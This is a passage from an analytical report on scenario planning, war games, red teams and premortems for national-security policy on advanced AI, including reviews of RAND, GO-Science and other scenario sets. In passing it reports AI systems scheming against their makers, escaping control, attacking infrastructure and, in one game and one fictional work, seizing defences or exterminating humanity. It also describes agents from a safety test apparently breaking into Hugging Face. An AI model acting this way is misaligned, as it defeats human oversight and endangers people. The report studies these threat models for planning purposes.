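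2. List the forces that could affect the decision. These include the supply of chips, new training methods, export controls, the free publication of AI models and the age of the grid's equipment.
3. Separate what is fairly certain from what is not. Much of the equipment will still be old in 2031, and rival states will still be probing it, so both facts go into every story. The ministry does not know how fast AI's abilities will grow or how widely the strongest systems will spread.
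4. Combine the uncertain forces. Two possible values for each give four futures.
5. Write a story for each future that explains how the world gets there from today. The people in it have to react believably. A government whose grid has failed twice will not leave its defences as they were.
6. Test each plan in each story, looking for where it fails and why.

| | Few actors have the strongest AI | Many actors have it |
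|---|---|---|
| Slow growth | A rival state spends years preparing one careful attack | Criminal gangs buy cheap hacking tools and make many small attacks |
| Fast growth | One government or company finds flaws faster than engineers can repair them | Hundreds of groups gain that ability within months of one another |

Watching the leading developers works fairly well in the left-hand column, where there are few of them, and hardly at all in the right-hand one. Repairs and manual controls help in all four futures, though less when AI finds flaws faster than engineers can fix them. The ministry has now learned that its first plan works only if the strongest AI stays with a few developers, an assumption it may never have written down. It still does not know which plan to choose, since that also depends on what each plan costs and how likely each future is.

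### What the four boxes leave out

None of the four futures is set aside for an attack that nobody ordered, though an accident like the break-in at Hugging Face could hit a power company in any of them. Adding a third uncertainty, whether people can control AI, doubles the number of futures to eight. Each further yes-or-no uncertainty doubles it again, so six uncertainties produce 64 futures and nine produce 512, far more than anyone would write or read.

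The two uncertainties in the grid are also cruder than they look. One company may have the strongest system while everybody else has a copy of last year's. If last year's system can already damage a power station, both columns apply at once. The grid also leaves out how the pace of progress might change over time. AI could improve slowly until 2029 and then quickly, which might do more harm than steady fast growth because the ministry would have spent three years preparing for slow progress.

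The equal boxes of a scenario grid also suggest that the four scenarios are equally likely. Suppose fast growth has a 40 percent chance, and that the strongest AI would spread widely in 25 percent of the fast futures but 75 percent of the slow ones. Slow growth with wide spread then has a 45 percent chance (0.60 × 0.75), while fast growth with wide spread has a 10 percent chance (0.40 × 0.25). Someone who treated the two uncertainties as unrelated would make a different mistake. They would multiply the 40 percent chance of fast growth by the 55 percent overall chance of wide spread and get 22 percent for the combination, more than double the correct 10 percent.

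Analysts who want to consider more than two uncertainties often use morphological analysis. They list the possible values of every uncertainty, look for pairs of values that could not occur together, and delete every future that contains such a pair. With nine yes-or-no uncertainties, ruling out a single pair removes 128 of the 512 futures. An analyst can therefore discard many possible futures by wrongly assuming that two things cannot happen together, and may assume this only because the two have never happened together before.

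### Four sets of AI scenarios

Four groups have published sets of scenarios about advanced AI for policymakers. Pavel, Ke and colleagues at RAND (2025) drafted the scenarios in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* from existing writing, then revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitics experts. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held the workshop with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry took part.

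The UK's Government Office for Science developed its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts, and replaced it with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, worked on its set from August 2024 to April 2025 and consulted 20 experts, none of them from AI companies.

| Set | Possible combinations | Scenarios kept | Range of AI progress | A future it omits |
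|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues | 8 | 8 | AGI arrives, or somebody stops it | AGI that changes little |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | 30 | 5 | From a stall at today's level to superintelligence | Weaker AI that people cannot control |
| GO-Science | 32 (in 2023) | 5 | From a slowdown after 2028 to a take-off | A take-off in which many countries share the lead |
| Centre for Future Generations | 512 | 5, each with two endings | From a technical ceiling to a take-off | An arms race over AI that disappoints |

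Pavel and colleagues looked for the futures with the greatest impact rather than the most likely ones. They combined two ways of developing AGI (one actor leads, or several race) with four outcomes, in which AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts. They assumed that AGI is possible and will transform the world. In their scenarios, development halts because governments fear the technology or go to war, never because engineers try and fail to build AGI.

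These scenarios are awkward for testing plans because one of their axes is the outcome. A planner wants to find out whether a policy would leave the country stronger, but the answer is already fixed in a story that ends with American leadership. The assumptions listed after each story are more useful for this purpose. In the first scenario, several democracies develop AGI and the United States comes out ahead, but only under two conditions that a planner can check: AGI favours defence as much as attack, and export controls keep China and Russia behind.

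Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined five speeds of progress, two levels of human control and three numbers of leading developers to build their scenarios. They favoured extreme futures because governments neglect them. They skipped AGI and went straight to superintelligence because they expect AGI to lead to it almost at once. They consider superintelligence that people can control highly unlikely, but included it because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

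For AI below human level, they kept only futures with good control, reasoning that weaker systems are easier to control and that people will use reliable systems more. This excluded the nine of the 30 combinations in which AI falls short of AGI and people still cannot control it. The break-in at Hugging Face, 16 months after the workshop, belongs among those nine. One of the five scenarios, "Precarious Precipice", does include catastrophic accidents with unreliable agents, but as one danger among many in a world where control mostly works.

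GO-Science built its first set of scenarios, described in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, from five uncertainties with two extremes each. The team removed the combinations that made no sense, which cut the list from 32 to 13, and experts then voted for the five they thought most varied and informative. For the 2026 version, the team separated job losses from the wider use of AI, making six uncertainties, and rewrote all the scenarios. This version scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. A score of 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than today's, so no scenario has AI staying at its current level. Even in "Slow Burn", the most cautious of the five, AI writes nearly all computer code by 2030.

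Only one of the five GO-Science scenarios, "Take-Off", has AI outperforming experts at virtually everything. In it, a partnership between the US government and American companies controls the best systems, the leading system secretly works against its makers, and nations barely cooperate. If a policy fails in this scenario, an official cannot tell which of these conditions caused the failure. A second scenario with fast AI progress but better control of the AI or wider access to it would have helped officials separate these causes. GO-Science also concedes that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be more widely used, an assumption that Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

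The British scenarios leave out any response by the UK government so that officials can use them to test policies. This is reasonable, but it makes the later years less believable. In "Transformation Economy", unemployment reaches recession levels and crowds protest against AI, with no apparent response from ministers.

The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. It then deleted combinations of answers it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. One was an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because governments would probably not make AI a security priority unless it was improving as fast as automated research would allow. Yet Jim Mitre had warned that a mistaken belief about a rival's progress could start such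 a race. The think tank also dropped futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers, not because it considered these futures unlikely.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five selected scenarios, each with two endings. In "Plateau", the slow scenario, developers run out of good training data and progress levels off by late 2026. There was no sign of that by October. In one of the scenario's endings, a breakthrough in 2027 restarts progress, so only one of the ten endings has AI hitting a technical ceiling and staying there.

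Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, place the five stories on a chart by how fast AI progresses and how few actors control it. They admit that they have not defined either measure precisely. This imprecision may be harmless in a workshop, but it means nobody will be able to tell later which part of the chart the world ended up in.

The four sets of scenarios are less independent than they look. Cass-Beggs, da Mota and two forecasters from the group behind *AI 2027* all advised the Centre for Future Generations on its scenarios. So did Jeff Alstott of RAND, whom Pavel and colleagues thank for supporting theirs. If the sets agree about which futures matter, that is partly because the same people helped to choose them.

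### Effects on confidence

GO-Science reports that departments across the British government have used its scenarios and regularly ask for them. This shows that officials find the scenarios useful, but it doesn't show that they make better decisions with them. Phadnis et al. searched for experiments on whether scenario planning changes managers' judgment and found three, all with students as participants. Two of them measured confidence and reached opposite conclusions.

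Paul Schoemaker, a specialist in business strategy, described four experiments in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993). Two were on the ranges that people give for uncertain quantities, and two were on whether people's beliefs are consistent with one another. Such ranges are usually too narrow. When people give limits that they are 90 percent sure contain the right answer, the answer falls outside them far more often than one time in ten.

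Schoemaker thought scenarios counter this overconfidence through another error, the conjunction fallacy. A detailed story feels more probable than it should, so in his account readers take seriously an outcome they would otherwise have ruled out, and they widen their ranges to include it.

Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek, who published the other experiment in 1996, found that scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts. The two results may not conflict, or may conflict less than they seem to, because someone can give a wider range and also feel surer of it. An analyst might move from a tentative forecast of 10 to 20 attacks to a confident forecast of 5 to 60. An official who hears that a scenario exercise raised or lowered confidence should ask whether this refers to the width of the range or to how sure the analyst felt, because the width matters more for a budget.

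Widening a forecast range improves it only if it was too narrow. The forecasters who guessed far too low on the MATH benchmark would have benefited from considering a scenario in which performance jumped suddenly. But an analyst who predicts between zero and a million serious cyberattacks next year will almost certainly be right, and the range will be too wide to be useful. A fair experiment would compare the ranges people give with and without scenarios, measuring both how often the true value falls inside them and how wide they are.

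Phadnis et al. then tested working experts, who judged long-term investments before and after using scenarios. Using several scenarios neither raised nor lowered the experts' confidence overall. But they liked a particular investment more after considering it in a scenario where it proved useful, and less after one where it did not. Whoever picks the scenarios can therefore influence the decision. Officials who had just worked through "Take-Off" would probably support emergency AI controls more strongly than officials who had just worked through "Slow Burn".

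The experts also leaned towards more flexible options after using several scenarios. This is the closest thing to evidence that scenarios affect decisions as well as opinions. Flexibility sounds sensible when the future is uncertain, but flexible options usually cost more, and the study could not show whether the new choices would turn out better over the following decades.

### Imagined outcomes seem likelier

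Imagining even one outcome can make it seem more likely. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning, without giving them any new information about the candidates. He reported in 1978 that each group tended to think the result it had imagined was more likely. He found a similar effect, again without new information, when people imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team.

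Derek Koehler reviewed experiments of this kind in 1991. Explaining why something might happen had much the same effect as imagining it. Koehler suggested that people have to treat an outcome as true for a while to explain it, and that this affects how they interpret the evidence afterwards. Someone who has just explained how AI could bring down a power grid might notice reports of software flaws but overlook reports that engineers have fixed them. The effect weakened when people also had to explain the opposite outcome.

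These experiments were short, and most of the participants had little at stake. An intelligence analyst who works on a scenario for three months will learn facts that justify some of the change in her estimate. She will also have spent far longer imagining the outcome than Carroll's participants did. It is hard to say whether the facts or the imagining changed her estimate more, and she may not be able to tell.

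### Tetlock's experts

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring political experts' predictions, tried scenario exercises on specialists and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In the early 1990s he asked them about possible futures for Canada, where Quebec might secede, and for Japan. After the experts had worked through scenarios, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100 percent. If an expert gives a 60 percent chance to Quebec leaving Canada and a 60 percent chance to it staying, at least one of those figures must be too high.

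Tetlock had sorted his experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but scenario exercises inflated their probability estimates more. They were good at seeing how a story could come true, and when given several stories they believed too many. Hedgehogs more easily dismissed stories that clashed with their big idea. A ministry that recruits open-minded people for its scenario team may therefore be choosing those most prone to this error.

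Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow found a similar result when they asked experts how the Cuban missile crisis might have ended. Those who considered the possible routes to war one by one judged a violent ending more likely, as the unpacking effect would predict.

### Wider thinking with worse probabilities

Schelling warned that planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. Writing a scenario makes a future familiar. This can correct that mistake, but it can also lead planners to think the future is probable because it is familiar, and the same person can experience both effects in one day.

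Suppose an analyst at the ministry in the earlier example starts with the four probabilities worked out for the grid. She then reads four stories, and the one about hundreds of groups attacking at once is the most gripping. The figures in the last two columns are invented.

| Future | Before the stories | After the stories | Scaled to total 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow growth, few actors | 15% | 20% | 14% |
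| Slow growth, many actors | 45% | 50% | 36% |
| Fast growth, few actors | 30% | 40% | 29% |
| Fast growth, many actors | 10% | 30% | 21% |
| Total | 100% | 140% | 100% |

The exercise has helped her, because she might otherwise have left the fourth future out of her plans, and now she will ask what the grid would need to survive it. But her probabilities are now impossible, and she has learned no fact that would justify raising the fourth from 10 percent to 30. If the ministry funds defences in proportion to her figures, it will spend too much on the most exciting scenario.

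### Repairing the probabilities

The simplest remedy is to make people revise their probabilities until they total 100 percent. This removes the contradiction but leaves some of the inflation. After scaling, as the last column of the table shows, the analyst gives the fourth future 21 percent, still about double her original estimate. The most likely future has dropped from 45 percent to 36, although nothing she read counted against it. She would do better to return to the stories and ask which of her increases she can defend.

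Requiring the probabilities to add up to 100% also makes sense only when exactly one of the scenarios must come true, and most published sets do not meet that condition. GO-Science states that its five scenarios are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will contain elements of each. The CIGI workshop's five scenarios come from a list of 30 combinations, so the rest need a share of the probability too. Before asking anyone for probabilities, a scenario team would have to define each scenario's boundaries clearly enough that somebody could later check whether it came true, and add a category for everything else. Without that category, people assign all the probability to the scenarios they are given, as they did with the pruned fault trees.

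Some groups avoid the problem by withholding probabilities. GO-Science puts them outside the scope of its work. The Centre for Future Generations considered including them but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions leading to it, not about which was likelier. Withholding probabilities prevents readers from fixating on a doubtful number and ignoring everything below 10 percent. But readers form impressions of likelihood anyway, and Carroll's experiments suggest that the stories will influence those impressions. If the scenario team supplies no odds, the officials who divide the budget will also have to use their own, which nobody will be able to check.

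Sarma and colleagues would use forecasts and scenarios together. They want planners to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to write, particularly harsh ones for which nobody has prepared, and they warn against settling on futures that feel comfortable and probable. They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions. For the grid, a useful question would be how the chance of wide spread changes if governments restrict the publication of AI models.

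Koehler's review suggests an easier precaution, which is to give the opposite outcome an equally good story. GO-Science did something like this in 2026 when it added "Augmented Growth", a scenario in which the economy booms and people keep most of their work, to balance the risks with more of the benefits. Scenario sets often favor disasters because they are easier to write vividly than a year in which engineers repair the grid's software and nothing goes wrong.

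The order of work may matter as much as the wording. A ministry could collect its analysts' probabilities before and after they read any stories, and ask them to explain every change. An analyst who learns from a story that the substations all use the same software has a good reason to raise an estimate, but one who merely finds the future easier to picture does not. Alternatively, the ministry could get the probabilities from a second team that has seen only a one-line definition of each future. That team would miss some of what the writers had learned, so the two groups would still need to compare notes, starting with any large gaps between their figures.

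## Exercises, red teams and fiction

Unlike the reader of a written scenario, who can put it aside when it becomes uncomfortable, someone playing the secretary of defense in a simulated crisis has to recommend something before the session ends, in front of colleagues who may object. Exercise designers hope this pressure will expose habits that fail in an unfamiliar future. Red teams, devil's advocates and premortems put similar pressure on a single plan.

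### How a Day After exercise works

Before AGI became a worry, RAND used its "Day After" method to study nuclear proliferation and then, as its *Strategic Information Warfare* describes, attacks on information systems. The current series covers crises that advanced AI might cause, with titles such as Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and Cyber Surprise. Rich Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

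Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, explain the format. Ten to 16 people spend two hours as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The session has two turns:

1. An expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers their questions.
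2. They discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend one to the president.
3. A second briefing changes the crisis, usually for the worse, and they recommend again.
4. They look back at their first response. Some groups also work out what could have prevented the crisis.

The game has no winner, and nobody scores the players' decisions. A notetaker records the discussion, and RAND analysts compare the notes from several runs. They look for the questions that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the "playbooks" they wanted someone to have written in advance. The analysts also infer needs that no player stated, so they could end up finding what they expected.

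RAND has published results from several scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers a race to build AGI, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a virus designed with AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that RAND's European arm ran for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

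| Exercise | Runs | Crisis | A question players struggled with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year; then an American company says it has AGI and asks for government help | Are the technical claims true? |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles; a week later officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents did it | Who is attacking, and why? |
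| Viral Uplift | 10 | An accidentally released virus causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons | Does AI add to the biological threat or transform it? |
| European version | 3 | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks; then a freely downloadable rival appears with the same abilities | How dangerous is the model? |

The American format also relies on an assumption of continuity. Each crisis is set 12 to 18 months ahead, and the facilitator tells players to assume that politics, foreign relations and technology are otherwise much as they are today. This is practical, because nobody can learn a new world in two hours, but it means that players rehearse one enormous change in surroundings that have not adapted to it.

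### Familiar tools

In Two Moonshots, players often recommended more capital investment and looser energy regulation, measures a government might use to grow any industry. They also suggested the less routine step of giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

Players in Robot Insurgency wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure before the attackers reached it, but did not know which systems were most vulnerable. They started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which identifies what the country depends on rather than what a rogue AI could enter most easily. All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines, but then doubted that the government could.

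A familiar response can still be the right one. Players in Viral Uplift gave top priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help in any pandemic, no matter who or what designed the virus.

The European exercise tested reliance on a familiar tool. In the first turn, ministers could put pressure on the company that made the model, though this would do them some political damage because the state had funded the company. In the second turn, the free model took away that leverage. Officials whose only plan was to call the company's chief executive would have learned within the hour that they needed another.

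### Claims that players could not check

In Robot Insurgency, the best response to the attack depended on the culprit. Players thought an attack by China would be an act of war and might call for mobilising around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. Because a government could hardly do both at once, the players looked for measures that would help in either case, such as isolating compromised data centres and better protecting military communications.

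The difficulty for players in Two Moonshots was deciding whether to believe a company with a strong interest in what they concluded. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures. Others worried more about the technology's dangers and would have given up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Everyone had the same briefing, so much of this disagreement came from beliefs players brought with them, and the exercise gave them no way to settle it. European officials had the same trouble because they had only the developer's account of how risky its model was. Shamir and colleagues also found that the officials had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one.

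The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 offers a rough check on Robot Insurgency, which RAND had run more than a year earlier. RAND had identified attribution as the central problem. OpenAI took nine days to trace the attack to its own agents, close to the week that RAND's scenario allowed. The scenario did not include agents that came from a company's safety test, or investigators who could read the agents' messages and learn what they were trying to do.

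Players in 2025 had also asked for a way to analyse AI systems quickly. IST's respondents still complained in 2026 that the government had no independent way to test these systems, so the exercise had exposed a real gap early.

The makeup of the groups limits how much readers can infer about government from the results. The participants Smith and colleagues list add up to 50 people, of whom 17 were current or former officials. Eleven of the 17 played in the same run. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, chosen partly for their knowledge of AI, and they may have behaved quite unlike a working cabinet.

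RAND plans to rerun the scenario with some of the capabilities players requested. That would be a useful test, because people in a crisis may ask for things that would not help them.

### A game that its players can change

Thomas Schelling, who wrote about war games, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him. Another player can think of some of them. RAND's format makes little use of this, because the players learn of the same culprit in the second briefing whatever they recommend in the first turn.

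Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2017 and 2018, gives players more freedom. Its designers argued in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) that role play could reveal critical decisions and gaps in research. In the version they used most, four teams play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort along a "technology tree", a chart of which advances must come before others. Teams make these choices without seeing one another's. The facilitator then decides what happens, using each team's scores for money and for military, cyber and diplomatic strength.

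*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Spying and cyberattacks were widespread in the games. Companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it in private. Teams tended to split into American and Chinese blocs, and several often reached the most advanced AI at the same time. The losing side in a race frequently used force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation, but teams found it hard to cooperate and even harder to trust that cooperation would hold.

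The evidence from these games is the memory of three facilitators, who also designed the game and wrote the paper. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the games, and they regularly exchanged lessons, so their recollections are not independent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge all of this. For these reasons, the games should not be treated as 43 observations of how an AI race would go. Of the 38 games played outside conferences, 22 were for university or training courses, academics or student groups. The five conference games were for effective altruists, a community already very interested in AI risk.

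Some patterns also come from the rules. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that an invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. That ruling reflected the moderator's belief about the world, and another moderator might have ruled differently. The scenario ended in 2027 with an escaped AI exterminating humanity. TIME notes that the rules incorporate the designers' view that AGI is coming soon and is probably dangerous. The players' choices are better evidence than the moderator's rulings, though players were also trying to meet victory conditions that the designers had set.

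Gruetzemacher told TIME that he wanted players to leave with a more visceral sense of how fast things could go wrong. He and his co-authors report that even they were emotionally unprepared when a real product showed a sudden leap in AI, but they did adjust their thinking and their work. They also say running the game made them much more worried about a war over AI. Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, so it is hard to know how much of their added worry came from learning something.

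Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he started a planning process for the possible arrival of AGI, in which officials from several departments played American and Chinese moves against each other in the White House Situation Room. The details are classified. Sullivan came to take the risk of dramatic misalignment extremely seriously, but his successors mostly do not share his view. Much of what his staff learned from the exercises probably left the government when they did.

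### Playing the enemy

A red team thinks as an adversary would, or attacks the assumptions behind a plan. The best evidence for the method comes from role play. In 2005 the forecasting researcher Kesten Green reported results from eight real conflicts with the details disguised. Students who acted out the parties predicted the outcome 62 percent of the time. Game theorists were right about a third of the time, only slightly better than guessing. Green was an advocate of role play. His conflicts were also disputes among people, and nobody knows whether a person playing a rogue AI would do as well.

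A red team can also win an exercise without persuading its organisers. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a huge American military exercise, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the simulated enemy in the Persian Gulf. He passed orders by motorcycle messenger to avoid electronic surveillance, and sank 16 American ships with missiles and small boats. Because thousands of troops were waiting to practise the later stages, the organisers refloated the fleet and restricted what he could do next. The restrictions made it harder to learn what else he might have tried.

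Some exercises now use AI to play the adversary. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes one in which members of Congress played the US government and an AI agent played China's. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations, which should make it a more faithful opponent than an American guessing at Chinese thinking. But as with the 1962 Cuba estimate, an opponent built from past operations may be least reliable when the real adversary does something new.

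### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the group's view, whether or not he believes the argument. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups that had a devil's advocate with groups that had a dissenter who sincerely held the minority view. Sincere dissent led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three forms of devil's advocacy the researchers tried. In a related experiment that year, people who heard a devil's advocate thought of more arguments for the position they already held.

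These were small laboratory groups, and a ministry may have no sincere dissenter, in which case nobody would object unless assigned to. Earlier experiments on business decisions found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus.

Israel has tried assigned dissent for decades. After failing to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973, its military intelligence directorate created a devil's advocate office to challenge its own assessments. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, wrote in 2007 that experienced officers staffed the office and could send their papers directly to the director and senior decision-makers. The office still existed on 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people.

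Sincere dissent also failed. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's plan for an attack like that of October 7 more than a year before it happened, and had judged it beyond the group's abilities. In July 2023 an intelligence analyst warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Officials had the scenario in writing, so their failure was in dismissing it.

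One disaster cannot prove that the department was useless, because any errors it prevented would have left little trace. But an officer whose job is to object to every assessment will object to correct and mistaken ones alike, so his superiors learn nothing from the fact that he objects. They have to judge each argument on its content, and they may not have time to do so.

### What the premortem study measured

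The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem as a way to make doubts easier to voice. In a premortem for the ministry trying to protect its power grid from AI, the leader announces that it is 2031 and the plan has failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes writing down why. They read their reasons aloud in turn, and the team revises the plan. Because everyone has been asked to assume that the plan failed, a junior engineer who would otherwise hesitate to criticise it can safely point out its flaws.

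Articles about the method often claim that it makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, but the study credited with that figure did not measure whether the reasons people gave were correct. Klein's 2007 article in Harvard Business Review attributed the figure to a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. The study varied whether people explained an event as past or future, and whether they treated it as certain or merely possible. Certainty made explanations longer and more concerned with specific actions, while placing the event in the past made little difference. Longer explanations of why a plan failed may contain more useful warnings or just more guesses.

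In 2010, Klein, Beth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem more directly by asking 178 people to review a plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than other kinds of critique did. That is valuable if the plan was weak, but it made the reviewers less accurate if the plan was sound.

### Structured techniques in intelligence work

Intelligence agencies teach devil's advocacy, red teams and premortems among their "structured analytic techniques", which make an analyst's reasoning visible step by step. American agencies adopted them widely after the errors over 9/11 and Iraq but did little to find out whether they worked, and a 2016 RAND review by Stephen Artner, Rich Girven and James Bruce found no systematic evaluation. In the review's own pilot study, intelligence reports that used the techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes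 than reports that did not, although more careful analysts may simply have been more likely to use them.

A 2018 experiment by David Mandel and colleagues tested the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst lists several explanations and checks every piece of evidence against each. Analysts who had just trained in the technique judged probabilities slightly less accurately than analysts who had not, and both groups showed the unpacking effect. The average error fell by 61 percent when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to total 100 percent and then combined the judgments of several analysts.

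Another 2018 paper, by Welton Chang, Mandel, Philip Tetlock and a colleague, suggests why the techniques may disappoint. The people who designed them usually focused on one bias, such as overconfidence, and gave little thought to the opposite bias, which the same technique can make worse.

### Stories on commission

Starting in 2019, the French defence ministry's innovation agency hired science-fiction writers and artists for a "Red Team" to invent threats that France might face between 2030 and 2060. One early story described a floating nation of stateless pirates. The ministry kept some of the work secret, so it is hard for outsiders to trace any purchase or plan to a story.

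Fiction that nobody commissioned has a clearer record of influencing policy. After watching the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into a military computer, President Reagan asked whether it could really happen. His generals reported that the problem was worse than he thought, and in 1984 he signed the first presidential directive on computer security. The film was useful because officials checked its premise. A novel about a biological attack had a similar influence on President Clinton, though its premise was much weaker.

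Writers on AGI and war use the same device. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* opens with an American AI taking control of the country's defences in May 2030. The AI and a Chinese rival then destroy nearly all advanced technology within hours, without directly harming any human.

### Finding out whether any of this helps

Exercises can lead to real discoveries, such as that nobody knows how to shut down a robot fleet, or that officials turn to energy policy when they do not know what else to do. But players face only the crises that designers thought of, and few studies follow players after they return to work. Participants' own praise is weak evidence, since an engaging exercise can feel instructive whether or not it improves anyone's later decisions.

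A convincing study would randomly divide officials into three groups. One would play a two-hour exercise, another would get a two-hour briefing on the same facts, and the third would do its normal work. The briefing group matters because players might benefit just from learning about AI. Six months later, researchers would give everyone two new cases written by people who had not designed the exercise. In the first, a routine assumption would be about to fail, and in the second, alarming signs would have an ordinary explanation. Judges who did not know each official's group would score the responses. If the exercise had improved judgment, its players would do better on both cases, but if it had only made them more nervous, they would do better on the first and worse on the second.

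The study would need a few hundred people. If 30 percent of untrained officials would spot the failing assumption and the exercise raised that to 50 percent, researchers would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would need somewhat more because people who play together influence one another. Girven counted over 1,400 player hours, or about 700 places at two hours a session. RAND could therefore probably have run such a trial with the players it already had, if enough of them had been officials who agreed to random assignment.

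Researchers would also have to look at what the players' offices did after the exercise. They could check whether those offices wrote a contingency plan, changed a budget or set up a way to contact AI companies in an emergency, and whether the comparison groups did the same. To test the plans, they could hold a surprise drill a year later and see whether anyone used them.

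## Choosing plans when the likely future is unknown

Planners who cannot tell whether they expect too much or too little of AI can still look for plans that would work even if their forecasts are wrong. Richard Danzig, who complained in 2025 that officials were underrating AI, had argued in *Driving in the Dark* (2011) that the Defense Department should treat its long-term predictions as probably mistaken and buy equipment accordingly. Sarma and colleagues give similar advice about AGI. They rate trends in computing power and investment as fairly dependable signals but give specific arrival dates their lowest rating. They would rather officials ask how to prepare for a range of futures than ask when AGI will arrive.

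### Danzig on predictions that fail

American planners in 1990 did not expect the breakup of the Soviet Union, China's rapid rise, the end of Japan's long boom, an attack like that of September 11, or long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Danzig thinks better analysts could not have prevented these failures of prediction, because small accidents can change large events. In 2000, a badly designed ballot in Palm Beach County, Florida, led about 2,000 people to vote for Pat Buchanan when they meant to vote for Al Gore. Gore lost the presidency as a result, and Danzig doubts that Gore would have invaded Iraq.

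Danzig considers scenarios good practice but only a partial solution. From the 1960s the Pentagon measured most of its investments against one scenario, a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, on the theory that forces able to handle it could handle anything smaller. Armoured vehicles built for that war later proved vulnerable to roadside bombs in Iraq. More scenarios might have exposed the weakness, but he thinks scenarios only help to evaluate a strategy, and somebody still has to devise one. He proposes five remedies, and the last column of this table applies them to AI.

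| Remedy | What Danzig wants | A possible use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Decide faster, but put off what can wait | A second purchasing system for emergencies; software choices made late in a project | Authority to buy access to a new model within weeks |
| Make production more agile | Factories that can switch products | Spare computing power that operators can turn to a new task |
| Favour adaptable equipment | Platforms that troops can modify in the field | Networks that accept any company's model |
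| Build more for the short term | Equipment designed for replacement, not decades of upgrades | Contracts that last a year or two |
| Encourage diversity and competition | Rival designs among the services and allies | Several suppliers, so that one flaw cannot reach every system |

Danzig's cases do not all support his argument equally. Roadside bombs caused 50 to 80 percent of American deaths in Iraq between mid-2005 and early 2008. All the main types of bomb were apparent by 2004 or 2005, but the Pentagon did not act on requests for mine-resistant vehicles until late 2007. A National Defense University study that Danzig cites attributed the delay to resistance to buying them, partly because service leaders hoped such wars would be short. Faster procedures would have helped only if those leaders had wanted to use them. His most encouraging example, a programme that could make a million units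 of vaccine against an unfamiliar virus in 16 weeks, came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which also supported his paper.

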